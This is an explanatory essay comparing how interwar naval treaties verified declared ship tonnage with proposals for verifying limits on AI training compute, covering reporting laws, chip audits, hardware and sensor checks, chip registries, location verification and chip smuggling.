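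To check a foreign ship's tonnage, navies had only the declared figures and the judgement of ship designers. The treaties required navies to send one another the main dimensions of new ships, and an experienced designer could judge whether a ship's guns, speed and armour were possible at its declared tonnage. In 1935 British naval intelligence showed the Royal Navy's Director of Naval Construction the tonnage that Japan had announced for the *Mogami* class. He replied that the Japanese must be either lying or building their ships out of cardboard. The declared tonnage was in fact false, and the hull was also too weak.

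A designer who wanted to go further needed the ship's dimensions, and some of the published ones were wrong. The hardest to check was the draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline. In September 1941, a table in the Wairarapa Times-Age, a New Zealand newspaper, still gave *Bismarck* a draught of 26 feet. According to Weapons and Warfare, its draught was more than 34 feet when heavily loaded.

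Wark (1983), in *Baltic Myths and Submarine Bogeys*, examines British naval intelligence on Germany from 1933 to 1939. In a later book, *The Ultimate Enemy*, Wark argues that faulty intelligence did much to shape the British policy of appeasement. Maiolo (1996), in *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'*, examines the Admiralty's technical intelligence between 1936 and 1939. As the quotation in Maiolo's title shows, some people in Britain rightly suspected Germany of cheating, but without access to a ship nobody could prove that its declared tonnage was false.

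### Checking a tonnage against a ship's dimensions

Anyone with a ship's dimensions could test its declared tonnage with a short calculation. A ton of seawater takes up 35 cubic feet, so with all measurements in feet:

displacement in tons = length × beam × draught × block coefficient / 35

The block coefficient is the fraction of a rectangular box that a ship's underwater hull fills, where the box has the same length, width and depth as the hull. A barge fills nearly all of its box, while a fast warship fills about half because its ends are narrow.

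The US Navy issued cards to help its crews identify enemy ships. The one for *Mogami*, from the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches and a mean draught of 14 feet 9 inches. A solid box of that size would displace:

630 × 59.75 × 14.75 / 35 ≈ 15,860 tons

The official 8,500 tons is 0.54 of this, an ordinary coefficient for a fast cruiser, so the declaration passes the test. But Navypedia gives *Mogami*'s draught as 5.5 metres, or about 18 feet. With that draught and the same coefficient, the weight becomes:

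630 × 59.75 × 18 × 0.54 / 35 ≈ 10,400 tons

This figure falls between the 9,500 tons of the design and the 11,169 tons of the trials. The false tonnage had looked consistent because the draught was also false.

The calculation is only illustrative. A ship floats deeper when it carries more fuel, and the two draughts may describe different loads. The coefficient also changes a little with depth. The false draught did not fool everyone. A July 1937 item in the American journal *Proceedings*, which Warshipsresearch's *japanese heavy cruiser mogami harassed* (2017) summarises, gave the dimensions as 630 by 60 by 18 feet. Five years before the navy printed its card, a reader could have used those figures to calculate that a weight of 8,500 tons implies a coefficient of 0.44, which is improbably low.

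*Bismarck* gives a similar result. The table in the Wairarapa Times-Age listed the ship as 792 feet by 118 by 26, which implies a coefficient of 0.50 at 35,000 tons. The Battleship Bismarck Website gives the true draught in standard condition as 9.33 metres, or 30.6 feet. With that draught and the lower estimate of the ship's weight, 41,000 tons, the coefficient is also 0.50. The published draught and the declared tonnage were both about 15 per cent too low, so together they still implied the right shape for the underwater hull.

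A comparison with another battleship might have raised more doubt. The same newspaper table gives the dimensions of *King George V*, which imply a coefficient of 0.58 at 35,000 tons. If a British designer had assumed that *Bismarck*'s hull was equally full, the published dimensions would have given about 40,300 tons. That is close to the actual tonnage, but partly by luck, because the coefficient would have been too high and the draught too low.

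A country that lied about a ship's dimensions had good reason to falsify the draught rather than the length or beam. Observers could estimate length and beam from a photograph or from the size of the dock the ship used. The draught is under water and changes with the load, so even someone who saw the ship afloat could not easily tell what its draught would be in standard condition.

Utilisation is a similar weak point in the calculation for a training run. If DeepSeek had declared 10^24 FLOP for the same chip-hours, just within the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, the implied utilisation would have been about 11 per cent instead of 35. An inspector might find that suspiciously low, but utilisation was even lower in part of EngGPT2's training. An inspector who has to take the developer's word for utilisation can confirm only that the declared figures agree with each other.

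Estimates that ignored the declarations could be too high. Beside the official 8,500 tons, the *Mogami* card gives the US Navy's estimate of 14,000. With the dimensions on the card, that weight would require a block coefficient of 0.88, which is closer to a barge's than a cruiser's. By then the Japanese had rebuilt the ship and changed its guns, and Navypedia lists its standard displacement as 12,400 tons. The American estimate was therefore about 1,600 tons too high, unless it included fuel. The card also understated the engines' power, listing 90,000 horsepower instead of 152,000.

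The navy's figures for German ships were just as uneven. The Division of Naval Intelligence's August 1942 card for *Tirpitz* gave 41,500 tons, within about 3 per cent of the design figure in the postwar report. Its July 1942 card for the heavy cruiser *Admiral Hipper* still gave the 10,000 tons that Germany had declared in peacetime, although the United States had been at war with Germany for seven months. Reference works now put that ship at about 14,000 tons.

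### The *Gorizia* at Gibraltar

The Royal Navy normally had no access to Italian cruisers, but an accident in August 1936 brought one to a British base. *Gorizia*, the heaviest of the four *Zara*-class cruisers, was returning to Italy from a naval review at Kiel and stopped at Tangier on 24 August. On the night it left Tangier, a tank of aviation fuel near the bow exploded. According to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military history blog, the blast blew out parts of the bow. The crew turned back to Tangier and then took the ship to the British base at Gibraltar, the nearest place that could repair it, arriving on 25 August.

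The repairs required a dry dock, an enclosed basin that workers drain once the ship is inside. This exposes the whole hull, so anyone present can measure its shape below the waterline. They can also read the draught from the marks at the bow and stern as the ship floats in. From the hull's shape and the draught they can calculate the ship's total weight, then subtract the fuel and boiler water on board to get the standard displacement. A damaged ship may have water inside or parts missing, which adds some error, but *Gorizia* was about 1,700 tons over the limit.

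The British officials who examined *Gorizia* concluded that it exceeded 10,000 tons. This violated the Washington treaty, which had four months left to run and still bound Italy. Britain made no formal complaint. By 9 September the dockyard had finished the temporary repairs, and the ship left for the Italian base at La Spezia.

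## Declaring ships and declaring training runs

Britain learned *Gorizia*'s true weight only because of an explosion. Normally a navy learned a foreign ship's tonnage from the country that owned it, and the treaties specified what that country had to report. Most AI developers have weaker reporting duties than the naval powers accepted in 1936, although the European Union has the power to check on developers, which no naval treaty gave anyone over shipbuilding.

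### What navies had to report

The Washington treaty required each country to tell the others promptly when it replaced a capital ship or an aircraft carrier. The country had to name the old ship and give the dates on which the government authorised the new one and the shipyard laid its keel. It also had to give the new ship's standard displacement, waterline length, beam and mean draught, then report the tonnage and dimensions again on completion. Article XVI, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, required a country that built a warship for a navy outside the treaty to report on that ship too.

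The 1922 duty to report new ships did not cover cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 extended it to cruisers and to most destroyers and submarines, but allowed the report to arrive up to a month after the keel was laid. Other navies could therefore first hear of a new cruiser after construction had begun.

The 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reversed this order. In the first four months of each year, every party had to send the others its annual programme, which listed the number of ships it meant to build in each class and the calibre of their largest guns. Each party then had to send fifteen details of each ship and wait four months before laying the keel. If it made an important design change during that time, the four months started again. It could not lay down a ship it had left out of its programmes.

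The fifteen particulars covered the ship's name or designation, class, standard displacement, length, beam, mean draught, horsepower, speed, type of machinery, type of fuel, heavier guns, lighter guns, torpedo tubes, minelaying and aircraft. The owner had to report the date the keel was laid as soon as possible afterwards, and all fifteen particulars again within a month of completion. Each January it also had to report important alterations to finished ships. The recipients had to keep everything confidential until the owner published it.

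The extra particulars gave foreign designers more to compare. Naval architects estimated engine power with a rule of thumb:

power = displacement^(2/3) × speed³ / C

Here C is a constant taken from similar ships. The rule is not very sensitive to displacement. If a navy understated a ship's displacement by 20 per cent, the expected power would fall by only 14 per cent, and a foreign engineer could attribute a gap that small to the shape of the hull. A navy could also falsify the power figure, just as it could falsify the draught.

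Every figure still came from the government that owned the ship, and neither treaty gave other governments the right to board the ship, measure it or see its drawings. Germany accepted similar reporting duties in a second agreement with Britain, in July 1937, and continued to declare 35,000 tons for *Bismarck*. More detailed reports helped honest governments plan, and the four-month wait gave them time to respond to a new design before construction began, but neither measure stopped a government that was willing to send false figures.

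### What existing laws require of AI developers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the naval reports. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. It must also keep a technical file that includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training compute, training time and energy use. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

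This right to check improves on the naval treaties, but the Commission can use it only on companies that put models on the European market. The Act exempts military systems, and a government that trained a model for its own secret use would have no obligations to the Commission.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer must publish a short report on such a model's intended uses and restrictions by the time it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. All developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement.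 The law does not require a developer to announce a training run or disclose how much compute it took. On Kaplan's figures, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the law's threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

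The United States briefly had something like a keel-laying notice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about planned and current training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and about very large groups of chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| | Washington treaty, 1922 | London treaty, 1936 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
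|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must be reported | New capital ships and carriers | New ships of all the main classes | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
| Advance notice | No fixed period | Four months before the keel-laying | None before training; two weeks to report crossing the threshold | None |
| Size | Standard displacement | Standard displacement | Training compute | Not required |
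| Design | Length, beam and draught | The same, plus machinery, speed and weapons | Architecture, parameters and data | Intended uses and restrictions |
| On completion | Tonnage and dimensions again | All fifteen particulars again | File kept up to date | Published report on release |
| Right to check | None | None | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model | No routine inspection |

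Scher and colleagues' draft would add the advance notice that these laws lack by requiring developers to get written approval before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP. The four-month waiting period from 1936 would not transfer directly to training runs. It was a small part of the years needed to build a battleship, whereas DeepSeek finished pretraining its model in less than two months. With runs this short, other governments would have to do most of their checking before or during training.

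### A scheme for auditing a company's chips

Under Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal, companies would report on all their computing instead of declaring individual training runs. They would measure it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip.

Each company would first keep a database of every job its chips run. An entry for a research job would list the job's owner, chip type, time, code and datasets. Because AI agents now start many jobs, the entry would also link to the agent that launched the job and to any further jobs it started. An entry for a job that ran a finished model would list the model, how much text it processed and whether the results would go into later training.

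The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and classify the jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgement. The main distinction is between work that makes AI more capable and work that does not. A job that improves capabilities at all belongs in the first group, even if it also improves safety. The company would separately estimate how much of its computing capacity was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in service.

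In Dean and Larsen's example, 64 per cent of a company's computing goes to capabilities research and 19 per cent to serving customers. Another 2 per cent serves customers but also produces training material, which brings the capabilities total to 66 per cent. Misuse filters and other research take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent is idle.

The company would publish these totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 per cent of the computing in that group was really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including some of it (1 − 0.9^30). If the figure was 2 per cent, the chance would be 45 per cent in one report and 97 per cent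 over six reports, or about three months. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

A third-party auditor would verify the published figures. Dean and Larsen suggest including the figures first in the risk framework that SB 53 requires, and later in company accounts or another channel where a false statement brings serious liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully. But they accept that executives might still lie, or that staff might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

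Counting hours avoids one weakness of counting operations, because an auditor can check how long a chip spent on each kind of work without knowing its utilisation. But the result is only a share of one company's computing, so a foreign government could not use it to determine whether a particular run had exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

The scheme also depends heavily on how it classifies work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition but consider the boundaries too fuzzy to capture exactly which work improves capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. Harmless work would then use up some of a company's allowance, but the company would gain less by relabelling its projects.

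Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. If this means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, a company that declared 20 per cent for capabilities could be using 26 per cent, or 30 per cent more than it declared. Most of the false tonnages of the 1930s were off by a smaller proportion. But 26 per cent is still far below the original 66 per cent, so the slowdown would survive errors of this size. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and write that they are not very confident in any given detail.

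*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's work into two parts. The auditor has to confirm that the chips it can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no others. Even a perfect log of the declared chips would be of little use if the prohibited work was running on undeclared ones.

### Six layers of checks

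The fullest account of how one government could check another's declarations is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper. It assumes that a state may be determined to cheat and that its chip designers, data centres and AI companies may all help. It proposes six kinds of check, called layers. Each should be able to detect a violation largely without the others, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

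| Layer | What it needs | What existed in July 2025 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips that run only approved software and sign records of their work | Limited versions in some commercial chips | Designs that could resist a hostile state |
| Network taps | Devices, vetted by both sides, that copy data passing between chips | Possibly some adaptable equipment | Suitable taps, and software to match the data to the declared work |
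| Analog sensors | Meters on chips or racks, and a secure cluster to repeat samples of the work | Basic measurements such as power use | A reliable way to calculate operations from the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Private contact with staff, and protection or rewards for them | Established practice in other fields | Evidence that enough people would speak |
| Interviews | Access to employees | Established practice in other fields | Evidence that people could not lie successfully |
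| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Existing agencies | Evidence other countries could trust |

Navies between the wars relied on national intelligence, supplemented by the judgement of their ship designers. The other two layers that depend on people would also have been possible in the 1930s. Building a warship took thousands of shipyard workers, and some of them must have known that its declared armour or draught was false. No treaty gave them a safe way to tell a foreign government.

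AI projects also involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding staff at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Numbers like these increase the risk that a secret violation will be exposed, and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. But a state could restrict the work to a small, watched group, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce how many people a project needs.

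The security features in chips would, in principle, give the clearest view, because the chip would record which code and data it had used. Nvidia, Huawei and others have developed or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their encrypted data without revealing it to one another. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it for testing models confidentially. But these features were not designed to withstand a state that owns the chips and perhaps the factory. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. Hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

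Network taps and sensors avoid this problem because they are separate from the AI chips. Each side could inspect their design, and engineers could add them to existing data centres. The strongest taps would have to capture all the traffic between chips, which would mean redesigning some of the most advanced networking equipment. Taps are also useless if the data is encrypted and the inspectors lack the key. Sensors are simpler, but keeping the margin of error small might require one for each chip, which would mean millions across large data centres. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

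Baker and colleagues say that a determined state could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary published by the research organisation FAR.AI, shows that the field has since grown, with more than 100 researchers and engineers meeting in May 2026 to discuss these methods, including sensors and Confidential Computing. But in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judged in December that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. He is not an expert and used AI to help write his survey, but his conclusion fits Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems. He adds that without these tools, a treaty to pause training would probably have to shut data centres down, because inspectors and satellites could verify a shutdown.

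The proposed cap of 10^24 operations is also below the scale these layers were designed for. Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, two thousand H100s would perform about 10^25 useful operations in two months, ten times the cap. Sampling and approximate measurements can miss small violations, so checks that would expose a very large run might not expose one just over the cap.

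### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

The naval powers could have given one another the right to inspect ships, but an inspector who went through a battleship to estimate its weight would also have seen the thickness of its armour and the arrangement of its magazines. These details would help an enemy decide what shells to fire and where to aim them.

This problem is central to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it makes the state easier to attack. If no form of inspection does both, the two sides keep arming even when both would prefer a limit. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in three periods, including the great-power competition between the wars.

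The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because an inspector who copied a model's parameters would have the model itself, while a naval inspector could take away only notes about a battleship. The declarations Baker and colleagues describe would include these parameters as well as the training code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The location of a data centre is less sensitive. It could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

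Inspectors, however, need only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, so they do not need to take the secrets away. In one arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and operates a small group of computers, while the inspected side controls the building and everything that leaves it. The developer's code and data go in, and only an agreed result comes out. One hundred pass-or-fail answers contain at most 100 bits. The parameters of a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, stored at 8 bits each, take up about 5.4 trillion bits, so an inspector could not smuggle out a useful part of them in the answers.

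*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal on MIRI's website, combines network taps with a sealed environment of this kind. The environment would release only a disclosure in a format both sides had agreed in advance. The two sides would repeat one another's calculations, compare the results and physically watch the equipment, so the design does not need any digital component that both sides trust.

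The weak point is the choice of tests. A developer that knows every test in advance can prepare for them, but one that doesn't has to trust that the tests won't reveal more than they should. A human inspector who could ask follow-up questions would find more problems but would also learn more. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this, because the two sides could erase an auditor's memory afterwards.

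Cryptographic proofs can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. If that is the extra computing for each response, proving one response in a hundred would add 70 to 95 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, and proving one in a thousand would add 7 to 9.5 per cent.

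FlashProve covers only inference, which is the use of a finished model. Lui (2026) writes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking that training has stayed below a FLOP limit is arguably harder than checking that chips are doing no training at all. A compute cap needs the harder check because it permits training up to the limit.

### What would replace the measured draught

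An inspector could read a ship's draught in dry dock without relying on the owner or seeing much of the interior. Utilisation is the figure that most needs independent measurement in a training run, and inspectors would otherwise have to take it from the developer.

Inspectors might check declared work by measuring a chip's electrical current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used an external coil to measure the current supplied to an AI chip. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training, and fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference. Current that did not fit the model raised an alarm. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short intervals that contained training, even when Kimpson used five strategies to disguise it. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 periods of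 training hidden among declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on them. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work at the start. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault.

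Kimpson's sensor is close to measuring a ship's draught, because the operator does not supply the reading. But it shows only whether a chip is training, which would be enough to enforce a complete halt. To enforce a cap, inspectors would also need to know how many operations the chip performed during training.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors rerun random segments of a declared training run on secure computers and compare the results. If the inspectors used the same type of chip, they could also time each segment and so estimate the utilisation themselves.

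Suppose again that DeepSeek had declared only 10^24 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 11 per cent. If a rerun showed that the same code normally achieved 35 per cent, the declared work should have taken only about 0.81 million of its 2.664 million chip-hours. DeepSeek would have to explain what its chips were doing for the other 1.85 million. Power readings could help show whether the chips had been idle.

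This would work less well if a developer had deliberately made its declared program inefficient, because the rerun would be slow too. Inspectors would then need to know how fast a competent engineer could have made the program run, a calculation that Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. A slow program would not by itself prove cheating, because an honest developer can also be inefficient, as the case of EngGPT2 shows.

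## Tracking chips and finding undeclared ones

Sensors and reruns can test only the work done on chips that inspectors know about, so a compute cap also needs a way to find undeclared ones.

### Visible ships and closed islands

The naval powers seldom had to worry about undeclared battleships. Building one required a slipway or dock more than 200 metres long, thousands of workers, and guns and armour that few factories could make. *Bismarck* took four years from keel-laying to commissioning. When Japan built *Yamato* and its sister *Musashi* after the treaties had lapsed, it hid the work behind fences and hanging screens. Foreign navies still learned that it was building battleships, though they badly underestimated their size.

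Naval bases on remote islands were much harder to check. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) records that the 1922 accords banned new fortifications and naval installations in a Central Pacific zone that included the Philippines and Japan's mandated islands. Japan had taken these islands from Germany in the First World War and governed them under a League of Nations mandate, which also forbade bases there. Neither ban came with a right to inspect. Japan admitted few foreign visitors, and Americans began to suspect that it was secretly fortifying the islands. In 1923 Earl Ellis, a U.S. Marine officer touring the islands disguised as a businessman, died in Palau, and his death fed these suspicions.

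Historians who studied Japanese records have generally concluded that the rumours were wrong for as long as the treaty lasted. During the 1930s Japan built harbours, airfields and fuel stores that a navy could use, but it began military construction in earnest only around 1939 and 1940. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft flew from bases in the Marshall Islands to bomb the American garrison on Wake Island. Because the islands were closed, Americans could not have known that the early rumours were false, or when they started to come true. Japan could have disproved the early rumours by letting foreigners inspect the islands, but that would also have shown a possible enemy how weakly they were defended.

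Undeclared chips would be more like the bases than the battleships. Eight H100s fit in a server that weighs about 130 kilograms, and a thousand H100s fit in one large room. A government that controls access to its territory could have many such rooms, and its rivals would hear rumours about them whether or not they existed.

### From the factory to a registry

Proposals for tracking chips combine several controls, because each covers only part of a chip's life.

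| Control | What it can establish | Cost | Maturity in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Paperwork and disclosure of customers | Companies keep records, but no regulator receives all of them | Resales and front companies |
| Chip registry | Who should hold each chip, and where | Administration and audits | Proposed | Chips sold before it began, and false entries |
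| Monitored sites | That any large group of chips elsewhere breaks the rules | Moving the chips and stationing inspectors | Proposed | Chips that owners never bring in |
| Signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance of a server | Low, because it is mostly software | Demonstrated on H100s | Chips that do not reply |
| Physical inspection | That a chip was at a site on a given day | High for each chip | Long established in other fields | Sites that inspectors do not know about |
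| Power use and imagery | That a large unexplained site exists | Low where satellites already cover the area | In use, but only as supporting evidence | Small sites |

Chips are easiest to count at the factory because very few companies can make advanced ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of those that American firms design. Scher and colleagues rely on this concentration to track new production. But a manufacturer's records are reliable only if it knows who its customers are. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

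After manufacture, a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching its user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Most of this trade happens outside the United States, where American police can't easily intervene. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report of one deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

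The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, looks for such diversions using trade data, intelligence, tips from companies and checks on overseas buyers. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) reports, citing a Reuters investigation. To fill the gap after the first sale, a report from the Center for a New American Security (2025) proposed that companies notify the bureau of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

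A chip registry would extend this to all chips, including those that never cross a border. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry, along with a record of each chip's successive owners and identity checks on buyers. It acknowledges that some mechanisms in the plan are not ready, particularly those that need hardware changes.

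Using the registry, inspectors would take the number of chips ever made, subtract those confirmed destroyed and those whose location they had checked, and treat the rest as missing. But factories sold millions of chips before any registry existed, and owners may no longer know where they all went. Chips also fail, and an owner could report a working chip as scrap. The registry would therefore need disposal rules for dead chips, as the Washington treaty had for battleships, and inspectors would have to see the remains.

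### Concentrating chips in monitored sites

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, which would make violations easier to prove. An inspector who found 500 chips in an unregistered building would not have to show that anyone had trained a model on them, because keeping them there would already be a breach.

The draft assigns the intelligence and police agencies of member countries to find the chips that owners did not bring in. They would start from sales records and mandatory reports, then look for the rest through whistleblowers, electricity use, public information and short-notice inspections. The plan therefore depends most on national intelligence when the most chips are unaccounted for.

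The exemption for small groups also means that a country could legally have thousands of groups of sixteen chips or fewer outside the monitored sites. Baker and colleagues include large, decentralised collections of chips, along with hidden data centres, among the things that verification has to rule out. A lower limit would help, but it would also put more universities and small companies under inspection.

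### Measuring location by signal delay

Location verification would let inspectors check the registry's entries without visiting each site. The most developed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. The chip's distance from the server therefore can't exceed:

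maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km. Beijing is about 4,500 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. In practice, the limit is tighter, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A late answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a slow network could also cause the delay.

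*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds this approach much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify. It estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million, about the price of 32 H100s, to set up and run for several years. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

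The American chip industry has reportedly said different things in public and in private about whether it can track chips on a large scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking measures then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the measures, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both statements and notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

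The server also has to identify which chip is responding. Current designs rely on a secret cryptographic key stored in the chip, which an adversary with physical access might be able to extract. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. Nobody has yet shown that fingerprints would work for millions of chips or stay stable as the chips aged.

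A chip with no outside connection cannot respond. Some owners have good reasons to isolate their computers, so a missing response is a reason to inspect but does not prove a violation.

Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) also identifies remote access through cloud services as a gap. This gap matters less for a compute cap than for export controls, because the cap would apply to a training run no matter who ordered it. Inspectors would address it by checking the declared work.

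### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, is the most thorough comparison of these methods. It covers five kinds of check: site visits by inspectors, examination of chips that owners mail in, video inspections, inventory software, and methods that locate a chip remotely. The remote methods include satellite positioning, measuring signal delay, and inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

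A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, only site visits and signal delay met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. The study recommends that the US government initially accept any method that meets the criteria.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would find for its cost. Site visits never found more chips per dollar than signal delay. The result strongly favors signal delay, but it assumes the aims of export control, where an investigator mostly wants leads. Feldgoise says signal delay still has serious limitations and recommends site visits as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. The researchers also expect location checks to make smuggling more expensive,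 but say nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

A large advantage of site visits for a treaty is that inspectors can sample. If 1 per cent of a site's declared chips were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.99^300). The inspectors have to choose the time as well as the chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the Act, the main American bill on tracking, calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal background, but nuclear inspectors also use short-notice visits for this reason.

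### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling despite export controls gives some idea of how many chips can go untracked. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equal to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers containing its chips into China.

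Feldgoise is cautious about estimates of the total number of smuggled chips. Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes set a minimum. To estimate the total, researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS built statistical models that have to assume how much smuggling nobody has detected. The true total is twice the known amount if investigators have found half of the smuggling, but ten times the known amount if they have found a tenth, so the same evidence could support totals that differ by a factor of five.

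The scale of smuggling was hard to predict. The same think tank's earlier simulations, in CNAS (2023), suggested that a concerted smuggling effort could move anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. The top of that range was about 4 per cent of the AI chips the think tank expected factories to produce in 2025. The newer estimate averages 225,000 chips a year, towards the top of the old range.

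Smugglers took these chips out of the legal market despite American efforts to stop them, but most did it for money. A government hiding chips from a treaty could also use its customs service, army and secret budgets. But the treaty's inspectors would have some access to that government's territory, which American export officials mostly lack in China.

### How few chips would be enough

Suppose a registry should contain ten million chips, each as powerful as an H100. This is a round number for illustration. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10^15 useful operations a second, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a billion chip-seconds:

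time in seconds = 10^24 / (number of chips × 10^15)

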